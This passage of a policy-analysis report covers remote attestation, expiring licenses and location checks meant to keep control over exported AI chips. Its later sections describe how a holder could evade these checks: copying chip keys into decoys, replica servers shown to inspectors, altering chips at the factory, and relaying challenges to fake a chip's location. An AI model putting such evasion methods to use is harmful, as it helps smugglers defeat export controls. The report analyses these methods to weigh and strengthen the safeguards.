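# Remote attestation and expiring chip licenses against a holder who goes offline

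## Who holds the chips, who grants permission, and what has been proposed

Remote attestation and expiring operating licenses are two proposed ways for an outside authority to keep some control over AI chips that someone else physically holds. With remote attestation, a chip sends a signed report that proves its identity and what software it is running. With an expiring license, a chip runs for a set time or amount of work, then stops or slows down until it receives a new signed license. Advocates want these mechanisms mainly to enforce export controls, and in the longer run to support international agreements on AI. Both become harder to rely on once the holder disconnects the chips from the network.

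Suppose three countries pay for a large AI cluster and build it in one of them. They agree that every chip will need a new license each month, and that a license is valid only if all three have signed it. Two years later, the host country falls out with its partners, sends their staff home and disconnects the cluster from the network. What can the partners do with the signing keys they still hold in their own capitals?

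Once the host disconnects the chips from the network, the license issuers can't order them to stop or see what they are computing. The issuers can still refuse to sign next month's license. How effective that refusal is depends on whether the chips actually count down and stop on their own, how much licensed running time the host saved up beforehand, and whether its engineers can make the chips run without a license.

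The host in this story is the holder, the party that physically controls the chips, whether or not it has a right to use them. The three countries together are the licensor, the party whose signature the chips require, and the quorum is the number of countries that must sign. The story is invented, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a technical paper on building license checks into chips, raises the possibility of this kind of shared control, in which several parties must agree cryptographically before chips may run.

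### Chips, keys and signatures

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large amount of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most are GPUs, which were originally graphics processors. A cluster is a large number of accelerators joined by fast links so that they can work on one model together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a single developer with more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of the scale at the frontier. It also explains that people who want to govern AI look to chips because only a few companies can design and make the advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. High-end AI chips for data centers were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few others.

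Each accelerator carries firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Many computers already use secure boot, which stops them from starting if their firmware is not genuine. O'Gara and colleagues describe chip licensing as a close relative of secure boot, in which the chip needs both genuine firmware and a current license.

Both checks rest on digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message, the signer's computer combines it with the private key and obtains a further number, the signature. Anybody who has the message, the signature and the public key can then run a calculation that succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the message since. With *sk* for the private key, *pk* for the public key and *m* for the message:

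signature = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Verify(*pk*, *m*, signature) = yes or no

As long as the signature scheme itself is sound, nobody can produce a signature that passes without knowing *sk*.

A chip in a sealed building can tell a genuine license from a fake one without a network connection. The public key can be in the chip from manufacture, and the message and its signature can arrive on a memory stick.

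An offline chip cannot detect whether the licensor has withdrawn permission. A signature that was valid in March is still valid in June, and the holder can block a revocation message. Licenses expire so that permission lapses even if no message from the licensor gets through.

Attestation and licensing differ in who holds the private key, which matters when the holder has physical access to the chip. In attestation, the chip signs reports about itself with a private key stored inside it, and the verifier (the party that requests and checks the reports) has the public key. The holder must never be able to read the private key. O'Gara and colleagues note that a holder who could read it might load it onto a second chip and have that chip answer in place of the first. In licensing, the licensor keeps the private key and the chip contains only the public key. The holder may read this key but must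 not be able to replace it, since a chip loaded with the holder's own public key would accept licenses that the holder had signed.

### Where the proposals came from

The idea of using technical means to restrict exported technology to authorized users predates the controls on AI chips. *Digitizing Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examined it in December 2021. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department imposed broad restrictions on exports of AI chips and related equipment to China. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains the government's reasoning that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

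The controls have been hard to enforce. Exporters check a buyer against an official blacklist, but after the sale neither they nor the government has a reliable way to know who has the chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips from a reseller. The smuggler put them in a nearby data center for inspectors to find, and later sent them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can take years to expose one and get it blacklisted.

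When the Commerce Department tightened the export rules in October 2023, it also asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It suggested that chips with such hardware might be exempt from the controls, which gave chipmakers a commercial reason to be interested. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) on January 8, and the research organization RAND published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on January 18. The RAND paper's subtitle cites the two export classification numbers from which a chip with the right hardware might be exempted.

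Most later work builds on these two reports, and some of its assumptions come from their origin in export control, where the licensor is an American manufacturer or regulator and the holder is a foreign customer. CNAS's January report treats international agreements as a later application, to follow once the technology has been shown to work in less hostile settings. A cluster that several governments own jointly, and that one of them might seize, would come at the end of that sequence.

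### Reporting and permission

CNAS's January report divides the mechanisms into "verification" and "operating licenses". In verification, which includes remote attestation, the chip's user makes claims about what the chip is doing, such as how much computation a training run used, and protected hardware lets an outsider check them without seeing the user's data. A report cannot stop anything by itself, so someone must be able to respond to it with, for example, a fine, an inspection or a halt to further sales.

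An operating license is a digital message that the chip reads, and it provides a means of enforcement inside the chip itself. CNAS proposes using it when the owner is found to have acquired the chip in breach of export controls, or when the user refuses to take part in a legally required verification process. In CNAS's example design, every high-end data center chip has a hardened security module, a small dedicated processor that blocks the chip unless its firmware and, where the rules require one, its license are up to date. An operating license is separate from an export license, which is a government permit to ship goods, but CNAS suggests linking the terms of the two for exports to places where smuggling is likely.

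The literature often calls the licensing idea "offline licensing". CNAS's December 2024 paper states that it does not imply a kill switch, meaning a power to shut a chip down remotely at will, and that such a power would be undesirable. The licensor can withhold the next license but cannot revoke the current one. This benefits honest customers, because service stops only on a date they know in advance. In the story of the three countries, it also lets the host run its seized cluster until the end of the month, because the chips' licenses remain valid until then.

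A licensor could also combine the two families by renewing each license only after a satisfactory report, such as one showing that the chip is still in the country its maker sold it to. A holder who stopped reporting would then stop getting licenses.

### Four holders in three settings

How strong these measures need to be depends on who is attacking them. CNAS's January report defines three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues reproduce its definitions. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are caught.

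An honest operator with an air-gapped site belongs in the minimally adversarial setting, if it belongs in the scheme at all. An air gap is the deliberate absence of any connection to outside networks, which some data centers use to protect valuable models or secret work. Because the operator's chips do not answer remote queries, they look just like stolen chips from outside. O'Gara and colleagues list the conflict between remote location checks and air gaps among their open questions. One answer is to replace remote checks with periodic on-site audits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act, a US bill it campaigns for, would allow this, with air-gapped data centers in mind.

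The smuggler is a covert adversary, at least at first. The Malaysian scheme depended on inspectors seeing what they expected to see. Once the chips reach a country whose authorities have no interest in prosecuting anyone, the buyer has much less to hide and becomes more like an open adversary.

A covert private project is a company that secretly trains a model that the rules forbid, on chips it may have bought quite legally. It has money, skilled engineers and as much time with the hardware as it likes. It also has a business that it would like to keep. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a paper by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, deals with this kind of opponent, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies their reasoning to AI agreements. If *p* is the probability of getting caught, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the gain from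 cheating, then cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*

If a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion to a company and exposure would cost it $10 billion, detection has to work only slightly more than one time in ten to deter the company. Hardware that reveals tampering may be enough for such a holder if an inspector visits occasionally, which is why CNAS treats tamper-evident chips as a promising next step.

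A state that openly seizes a cluster already faces whatever penalties other countries will impose for the seizure. Being caught tampering with the chips as well adds almost nothing to those penalties, so *C* is close to zero and no detection rate can make the left side of the inequality larger than the right. The other parties can only try to reduce *G* by letting the licenses expire, which makes the seized chips less useful if the lock holds against government engineers who don't need to work in secret.

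*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts adversaries differently, into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. It argues that governance hardware should provide tamper evidence, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than absolute resistance to tampering. That standard is sensible for a covert project or a state that cheats in secret, but it does not help against a state that has already seized the data center. CNAS's division is more useful for judging which controls still work offline, because an attacker's indifference to discovery matters at least as much as its budget.

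### What exists in December 2026

No AI chip on sale appears to need a renewable license to run, though the best evidence is some months old. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering, which counts the work a chip does and would be needed for a usage-based license, as still requiring research and development, and cited an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes. The ratings are based on published literature, so Ansari could have missed a prototype inside a chip company, but a product on the market would be harder to miss.

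Many of the necessary components already exist. The H100 has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. Nvidia's data center GPUs check their firmware and have rollback protection, which uses a counter that can only increase to stop a chip from loading older firmware. CNAS doubts that these features would withstand someone with physical access. Remote reporting is already available. Google remotely verifies the chips in its own data centers, and Nvidia offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Systems for granting permission exist only as designs, which range from a single processor in a sealed case to thousands of small license checks spread across the chip.

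The closest commercial equivalent still sold is a software license. According to NVIDIA's product documentation page *Licensing*, a virtual machine on a supported GPU drops to an idle level of computing performance if it has not obtained a license within 20 minutes, and a licensed one also degrades if it loses contact with the license server for longer than a grace period. This is close to what the proposals describe, but software enforces it, and only where a customer deploys that virtual machine product. Intel On Demand operated closer to the hardware, charging customers to activate accelerators already built into their Xeon server processors. Intel has quietly dropped the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, and TechSpot reports that the project's public code repository was archived on November 10, 2025.

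CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could build adequately secure hardware in 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds another four years for the chips to become widespread. If the work had begun when the report came out, these estimates would make the chips widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032. Meanwhile, chipmakers keep selling accelerators without a lock. A firmware update might add a weak lock to some of them, but a holder who already has the chips offline would have to agree to install it.

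## Remote attestation, and what a verifier learns when a chip stops reporting

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data center chips, which can also check signed reports from the chips. But remote attestation works only if the chip responds. A holder can prevent that by unplugging a cable, and the verifier then has to decide how much to infer from the lack of a response.

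### One report, step by step

Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer puts a different private key inside each chip. The manufacturer also signs the matching public key with its own master key, which gives the chip a certificate. Anyone who has the manufacturer's public key can check the certificate and confirm that the key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one.

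Each time the chip starts, it measures its firmware before running it. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short number that a standard formula produces from the program's entire contents. Changing one character of the firmware gives a completely different hash. The code that takes the first measurement has to be permanent, because a holder who could rewrite it could make it record any hash.

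A verifier who wants to know the chip's state sends it a nonce, a random number used once. The chip combines the nonce with its stored hashes and signs the result with its private key:

report = (chip identity, firmware hashes, nonce)

The verifier checks that the certificate comes from the manufacturer and is still valid, that the signature matches the report, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. It then compares the hashes with reference values, the known good hashes for each firmware version. If any check fails, the verifier has reason to reject the report.

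Fleet Intelligence follows this sequence. According to NVIDIA, the customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or at the customer's request. NVIDIA's documentation page *Get inventory report* lists what each GPU's record can contain, including whether the nonce matched, whether the signature was valid, the certificate's status and any measurements that differed from the reference values.

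The nonce lets the verifier check that a report is fresh. Without it, a holder could record a good report in March and replay it in June, after replacing the firmware or selling the chip, and the signature would still be valid. A recorded report contains an old nonce, so the verifier can spot it. The holder also cannot collect replies in advance, because a 256-bit nonce has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

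If the verifier sends a nonce at 9:00:00 and has the reply at 9:00:01, the reply shows that the chip was running the reported firmware at some point in that second, but not what it was running at 9:05. An air-gapped site could in principle take part by having a courier carry nonces in and replies out on a memory stick, but the window would then grow from a second to hours or days. Existing services don't allow for that. Intel's Trust Authority service passes evidence about Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia for checking, and Intel warns that even a slow response from Nvidia may cause the nonce to expire.

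### What a report leaves out

If the holder has not extracted the chip's private key, a valid report shows that a genuine chip was running unmodified firmware a moment ago.

The report does not cover what the chip was computing, how much, or for whom. Genuine firmware can run a forbidden training job as well as a permitted one. The counters already in Nvidia's chips could supply some of the missing information, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile holder, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware. The report also omits the chip's location. Nvidia's record lists the city, country and coordinates with the server's details, separately from the entries for the GPU's signed evidence.

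Attestation works one chip at a time, but developers train frontier models on whole clusters. Nvidia's records group GPUs by server and by site but don't list which servers worked together on a job, so ten thousand valid reports could come from one huge training run or from thousands of small jobs for unrelated customers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, which could let a verifier confirm which chips are connected and, if the rules required it, limit how many can connect. They treat this as a subject for further research.

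Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For a cluster of H100s, the service has only the readings that software on the holder's own servers sends it.

Removed chips are also harder to detect in a large fleet, because some chips will miss checks through innocent faults. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 10,000 chips has a 0.1% chance of missing its daily check because of an innocent fault, and that the faults are independent. On average, ten chips will miss the check each day, and the chance that all 10,000 pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. So the verifier has to tolerate some missing chips. If it tolerates 1%, or 100 chips, the holder can remove about 90 and stay within the limit.

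### Location by reply time

Satellite positioning would be the obvious way to add a location, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and easy to fake. Most proposals use the speed of light instead. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

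*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and the 2 accounts for the trip there and back.

Suppose a chip's approved location is Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in the same city. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 17 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 km of the landmark and can't be in Shenzhen. If it replies in 20 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes both cities, so the chip may have moved or the network may just be busy. The holder can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light.

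Ordinary connections widen the circle even when everyone is honest, because light in optical fiber covers only about 200 km per millisecond, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A verifier could draw smaller circles by assuming that signals travel at fiber speed. But a holder could then use a radio link, which runs at nearly the full speed of light, to make a chip 900 km away appear to be 600 km away. Adding landmarks helps because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap, though a landmark that gets only slow replies does little to narrow the area.

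IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of methods by a Washington think tank, found timing schemes the most promising. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports a demonstration on H100s. The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judges methods by whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily a regulator can repeat them. It rates timed replies backed by physical inspections above mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software. It also warns that serious shortcomings in location checks have had too little attention.

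One of those shortcomings is accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a report by Tech Times, gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. By the formula above, 20 miles adds about a fifth of a millisecond to the round-trip time and 50 miles about half a millisecond, so even small network delays can prevent a verifier from achieving the best-case accuracy.

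Either figure is precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably separate two data centers in the same city, or central Singapore from Johor Bahru across the strait in Malaysia. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, as Voltgrid News notes, and a Chinese company can rent time on a chip that never leaves its approved building.

### When the reports stop

Suppose a holder disconnects a cluster an hour after it passes its daily check. The last report is still genuine, but it describes the cluster as it was before the disconnection. The next day's check gets no reply. A month later, the verifier still has only that last report, and without a reply it cannot use the reply-time formula to limit how far away the cluster could be.

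When a cluster stops reporting, the verifier learns only that it has stopped. The holder may have smuggled it abroad, lost its network connection, shut it down for repairs, gone bankrupt or moved it to an air-gapped network. Sometimes the fault is on the verification side. Intel's service, for example, issues no attestation result for an Nvidia GPU while Nvidia's verification service is unavailable. Nvidia's own records give the time of the last integrity check and a result, which can be "Unverified", "Degraded" or "Unknown", among others, but none of these labels distinguishes a stolen server from a broken one.

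Other evidence can help when the verifier knows where to look. Ansari describes estimating a site's computing from its electricity use and using infrared imaging to find undeclared data centers by their heat. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms. In the case where one of three countries seizes their shared cluster, the other two know exactly where the chips are. Heat from the building could suggest that the cluster is still running, but not what it is running. A smuggled cluster is harder to check because the verifier no longer knows where it is.

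The chips can keep running at full speed after they stop reporting. If they need licenses, the verifier can have the next one withheld.

### How much suspicion silence justifies

An invented example shows why silence alone is weak evidence. Suppose that 1 cluster in 1,000 is a diverted one, that 2% of honest clusters fall silent in a given month, and that diverted clusters always do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent cluster is a diverted one is

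P(diverted | silent) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. Out of 100,000 clusters, 100 are diverted ones and all of those go silent, along with 1,998 honest ones. Silence has raised the probability of diversion almost fiftyfold, from 0.1%, and yet about 19 of every 20 silent clusters are innocent. A government that punished every silent operator would mostly punish honest ones.

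The 2% is the number that rules can change. Operators could agree to announce planned outages, explain unplanned ones within a few days, and accept a visit if they can't reconnect. Honest operators would then explain most of their silences, and the verifier could concentrate on the unexplained ones. The table varies only the share of honest clusters that go silent without explanation.

| Honest clusters silent without explanation each month | Unexplained silences per 100,000 clusters | Chance that such a cluster is a diverted one |
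|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 2,100 | 5% |
| 0.5% | about 600 | 17% |
| 0.1% | about 200 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 110 | 91% |

The figures in the later rows are optimistic, because a smuggler can file an explanation too. If half the diverted clusters come with a plausible story about a failed power supply, the 50% in the third row falls to 33%, and the smugglers who filed those stories are counted among the operators with genuine excuses, so somebody has to check a sample of the explanations. Resale causes a similar problem, since a cluster may stop reporting because its new owner never took over the duty to report. CSET recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times.

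Inspections can distinguish diverted clusters from honest ones far better than waiting can. In the 2% example, suppose inspectors visit all 2,098 silent clusters and fail to find the chips at 95% of the diverted ones and, because of muddled paperwork, at 1% of the honest ones. That leaves 95 diverted clusters and about 20 honest ones under suspicion, so a cluster that fails its inspection has an 83% chance of being diverted. This would take about 2,100 visits in a month, which is why CSET expects timed replies to be cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. Timed replies can clear most of the clusters that answer, and inspectors can visit the others.

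Those figures assume that inspectors arrive with little warning. The smuggler in the Malaysian case had chips in place for inspectors to find and moved them afterwards. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises this problem with the US bill, whose inspections need only be "periodic", and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid it by coming at random or at short notice. If advance warning let half the diverted clusters pass, a failed inspection would still be strong evidence of diversion (71% in the example), but 50 of the 100 diverted clusters would have a clean record.

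The starting rate of 1 in 1,000 matters just as much, and nobody outside the smuggling business knows the true rate. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of CSET's researchers, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This diversion is unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. Among little-known resellers in a country that smugglers favor, the rate might be 1 in 20, and a silent cluster would then have a 72% chance of having been diverted, even with no reporting rules. A regulator therefore gains more from watching risky customers closely than from treating every silent cluster alike.

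### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented its monitoring tool in December 2025 as an optional service for data center operators who wanted to track their chips' temperature, power use and faults. Its November 2026 announcement makes the tool compulsory for one group of customers, "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which are younger cloud companies that rent out GPUs. Nvidia says the purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

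The service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

Besides attestation, the agent collects readings on utilization, memory, network links and errors. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the service uses server data and communication delays to locate GPUs. The customer can download an inventory file that Nvidia has signed, so an auditor can tell if someone edited it afterwards. But even an unedited file omits servers on which the customer never installed the agent, rather than listing them as silent, so an auditor would have to compare the inventory with sales records to notice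 them.

Fleet Intelligence's agent reads data from a GPU but can't disable it or change how it operates, and Nvidia said at launch that its GPUs contain no kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off smuggled chips. A holder who removes the agent loses a dashboard and perhaps the chance to buy more chips from Nvidia. That matters to a cloud company that wants next year's model, but hardly to a buyer who got the chips through a shell company.

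Nvidia has a conflict of interest because it is checking its own customers, so CSET would prefer that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time the replies and collect the reports.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad.

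*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, lists three forms the mechanism could take: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or location pings. A company's attestation is a written statement not backed by cryptography. The ping, the strictest option, would have a GPU signal its location when it comes online, so it could not locate a GPU that stays offline. Of the three, only inspection gives an outsider evidence about offline chips that doesn't depend on the holder's word.

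It is less clear who would pick the form. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the committee's text, reads it as leaving the choice to Commerce. Rehman also counts about four options, while Newsroom America lists three. The Heritage Foundation describes a bill under which companies choose their own method and Commerce can add others. If companies choose, many will presumably submit paperwork rather than have their chips answer pings.

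The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its best chance is the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defense bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. In November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the Senate's version. Rehman expected the final text in December.

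Opponents say the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately took the opposite view. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster concedes they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

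Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated facilities and a chip's location means little without that context. CSET thinks location checks are feasible at a "non-trivial" cost, and expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

Much of this dispute depends on what the checks are supposed to achieve. Timing a reply from a cooperative customer's chip is clearly possible, and the industry's claim became harder to sustain once Nvidia required location verification from a whole class of customers. The committee's text also requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, which would include inspections. Reliably locating chips that a capable government wants to hide is much harder, and neither Foster's anecdote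 nor the demonstration on H100s shows that anyone can do it.

Even in its strictest form, the Chip Security Act would only detect diversion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that nothing in the text may be read as requiring a kill switch. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill that would both track chips and keep them from starting up without a proper license, but the act contains only the tracking. Foster now intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs.

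## Forged attestation reports

If each license renewal depends on a satisfactory attestation report, a company that secretly trains a forbidden model can't avoid the checks by taking its chips offline, because their licenses would expire. It has to send false reports to keep the chips running.

A state that has openly seized a cluster has no need to forge reports. In the story of the three countries, the two partners know that the host has taken the chips, so they will refuse to sign the next license whatever the reports contain. A forger hides a violation to keep receiving licenses, while a holder who disconnects gives up on new licenses and has to manage with the old ones or get around the lock. A holder could forge reports for a year and then disconnect, but forgery would not help it after that.

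A forger also has to succeed repeatedly. If each daily check had an independent 1% chance of exposing the forgery, the chance of exposure within a year would be 97%. Real checks are not independent, because a trick that fools the verifier today will probably fool it tomorrow. A verifier therefore benefits from using several kinds of check. The kinds it needs depend on whether the holder is lying about the chip's identity, software, location or use.

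### False identity

Remote attestation relies on a chip's private key existing only inside that chip. A holder who copies the key can load it into a cheap decoy, leave the decoy in an approved data center in Malaysia to pass the remote checks, and move the real chip to China.

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, so a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key, not that the signer was the original chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves open how well current AI chips would resist extraction. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think extraction is possible because Nvidia did not design the relevant security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access.

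The damage from one leaked key depends on how many chips use it. Suppose a smuggler wants to hide 10,000 chips, each with its own key, and a laboratory needs a day to extract one key. Ten laboratories would take almost three years to extract them all. If all 10,000 chips shared a key, extracting it once would be enough to imitate any of them. The verifier could not fix this by rejecting the shared key, because that would also reject every honest customer's chips.

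If each chip has its own key, the verifier can look for duplicates, since two machines that report under the same identity can't both be the original. This catches a holder who runs fifty decoys on one stolen key, but not a holder who makes a single decoy for each chip and keeps the real chips off the network.

Once the verifier learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key by adding it to a list of keys whose signatures it no longer accepts. The holder can't block this, because the list is on the verifier's own computers. What happens to the chip depends on which key leaked. *SoK* (2022), a survey of processors with protected areas for sensitive code, reports that most designs have an identity key that certifies one or more separate attestation keys. If only an attestation key leaks, the chip can certify a new one after the manufacturer fixes the flaw. The identity key is harder to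 replace. Ansari reports that the H100's root of trust is a set of keys fused into the GPU at manufacture, so a chip whose permanent key has leaked may never be able to prove its identity reliably again.

Inspections can expose decoys that never produce a duplicate, although forgers can prepare for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest that a stronger inspection would have a powered-on chip confirm its identity cryptographically.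 A decoy with a copied key might pass that test, but an inspector who opened the server could see that the hardware was wrong.

They also propose random return requests, in which a regulator picks serial numbers from a registry and gives the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A smuggler whose real chips are in China would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest owners would be modest, since data centers already replace faulty GPUs (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs). But the embassy or consulate would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number or a replica.

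All of this assumes an honest manufacturer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's scheme requires trust in the company's hierarchy of keys, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake machine. That may not worry an American regulator checking an American company's chips much, but it would worry China in a treaty with the United States. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock down if their outputs differed. The blocs would still have to agree on the physical case around the two processors.

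### False software

The verifier also assumes that the hashes in a report describe the firmware that is running. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a method for attesting to the properties of AI models, considers two ways to forge a report: learning the signing key, or tampering with the relevant code or data undetected. A holder with the key can sign whatever hashes the verifier expects, but a holder without it has to make the chip report those hashes while it runs different firmware.

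Secure boot and rollback protection make it harder to run altered firmware, and physical protection makes it harder to reach the key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers a tamper-evident case sufficient for reports about past use, provided that the holder could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. If inspectors check chips at random, a company hoping to avoid detection can tamper with only as many devices as it can plausibly report as lost. The paper also describes a case whose electrical properties generate the secret key. Opening the case would change those properties, so the chip could no longer sign valid reports.

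The number of people involved also affects whether a covert scheme stays secret. Petrie and Aarne compare such a scheme with the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests. A company has to worry that one of them will talk, but a government can probably keep the secret better, even with hundreds of specialists, because it can assign them to the job as a matter of national security.

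A report can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None of them guaranteed that the connection ended at the machine that supplied the report. A verifier therefore shouldn't trust usage logs just because they arrive with a genuine report, and the chip should sign the logs as well.

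Someone could also alter chips at the factory, before they have an owner. Such chips would have real certificates and could send false reports from their first day. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a small random sample of finished devices and comparing detailed images of them with the approved design. If *n* is the number of altered devices and *p* is the chance that any one device enters the sample, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is

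1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In their example, 1,000 devices are altered and inspectors sample 1 in 1,000 devices, so the chance of sampling at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (Their footnote describes the formula as the chance that none is sampled, but the figure they draw from it is right.) Sampling 3 in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%.

The 63% figure also depends on the tests identifying every altered device sampled. If they miss half, the chance of detection falls to 39%. Even if they miss none, sampling is poor at catching small schemes. The chance is under 10% with 100 altered devices and 0.1% with one. Sampling would still make it hard to get enough altered chips through for a large secret training run, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a finished model may require only one compromised device.

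The calculation applies to production checks, where inspectors can sample any chip that leaves the factory. Once chips are in the field, their holder may be able to keep altered ones out of the sample by declaring them broken or moving them before a visit.

### False location

A chip with an intact key can still appear to be at the approved site when it is elsewhere, if equipment at the site relays the verifier's challenges to the chip and sends back its genuine replies. The relay exploits the time the verifier allows for ordinary network delays.

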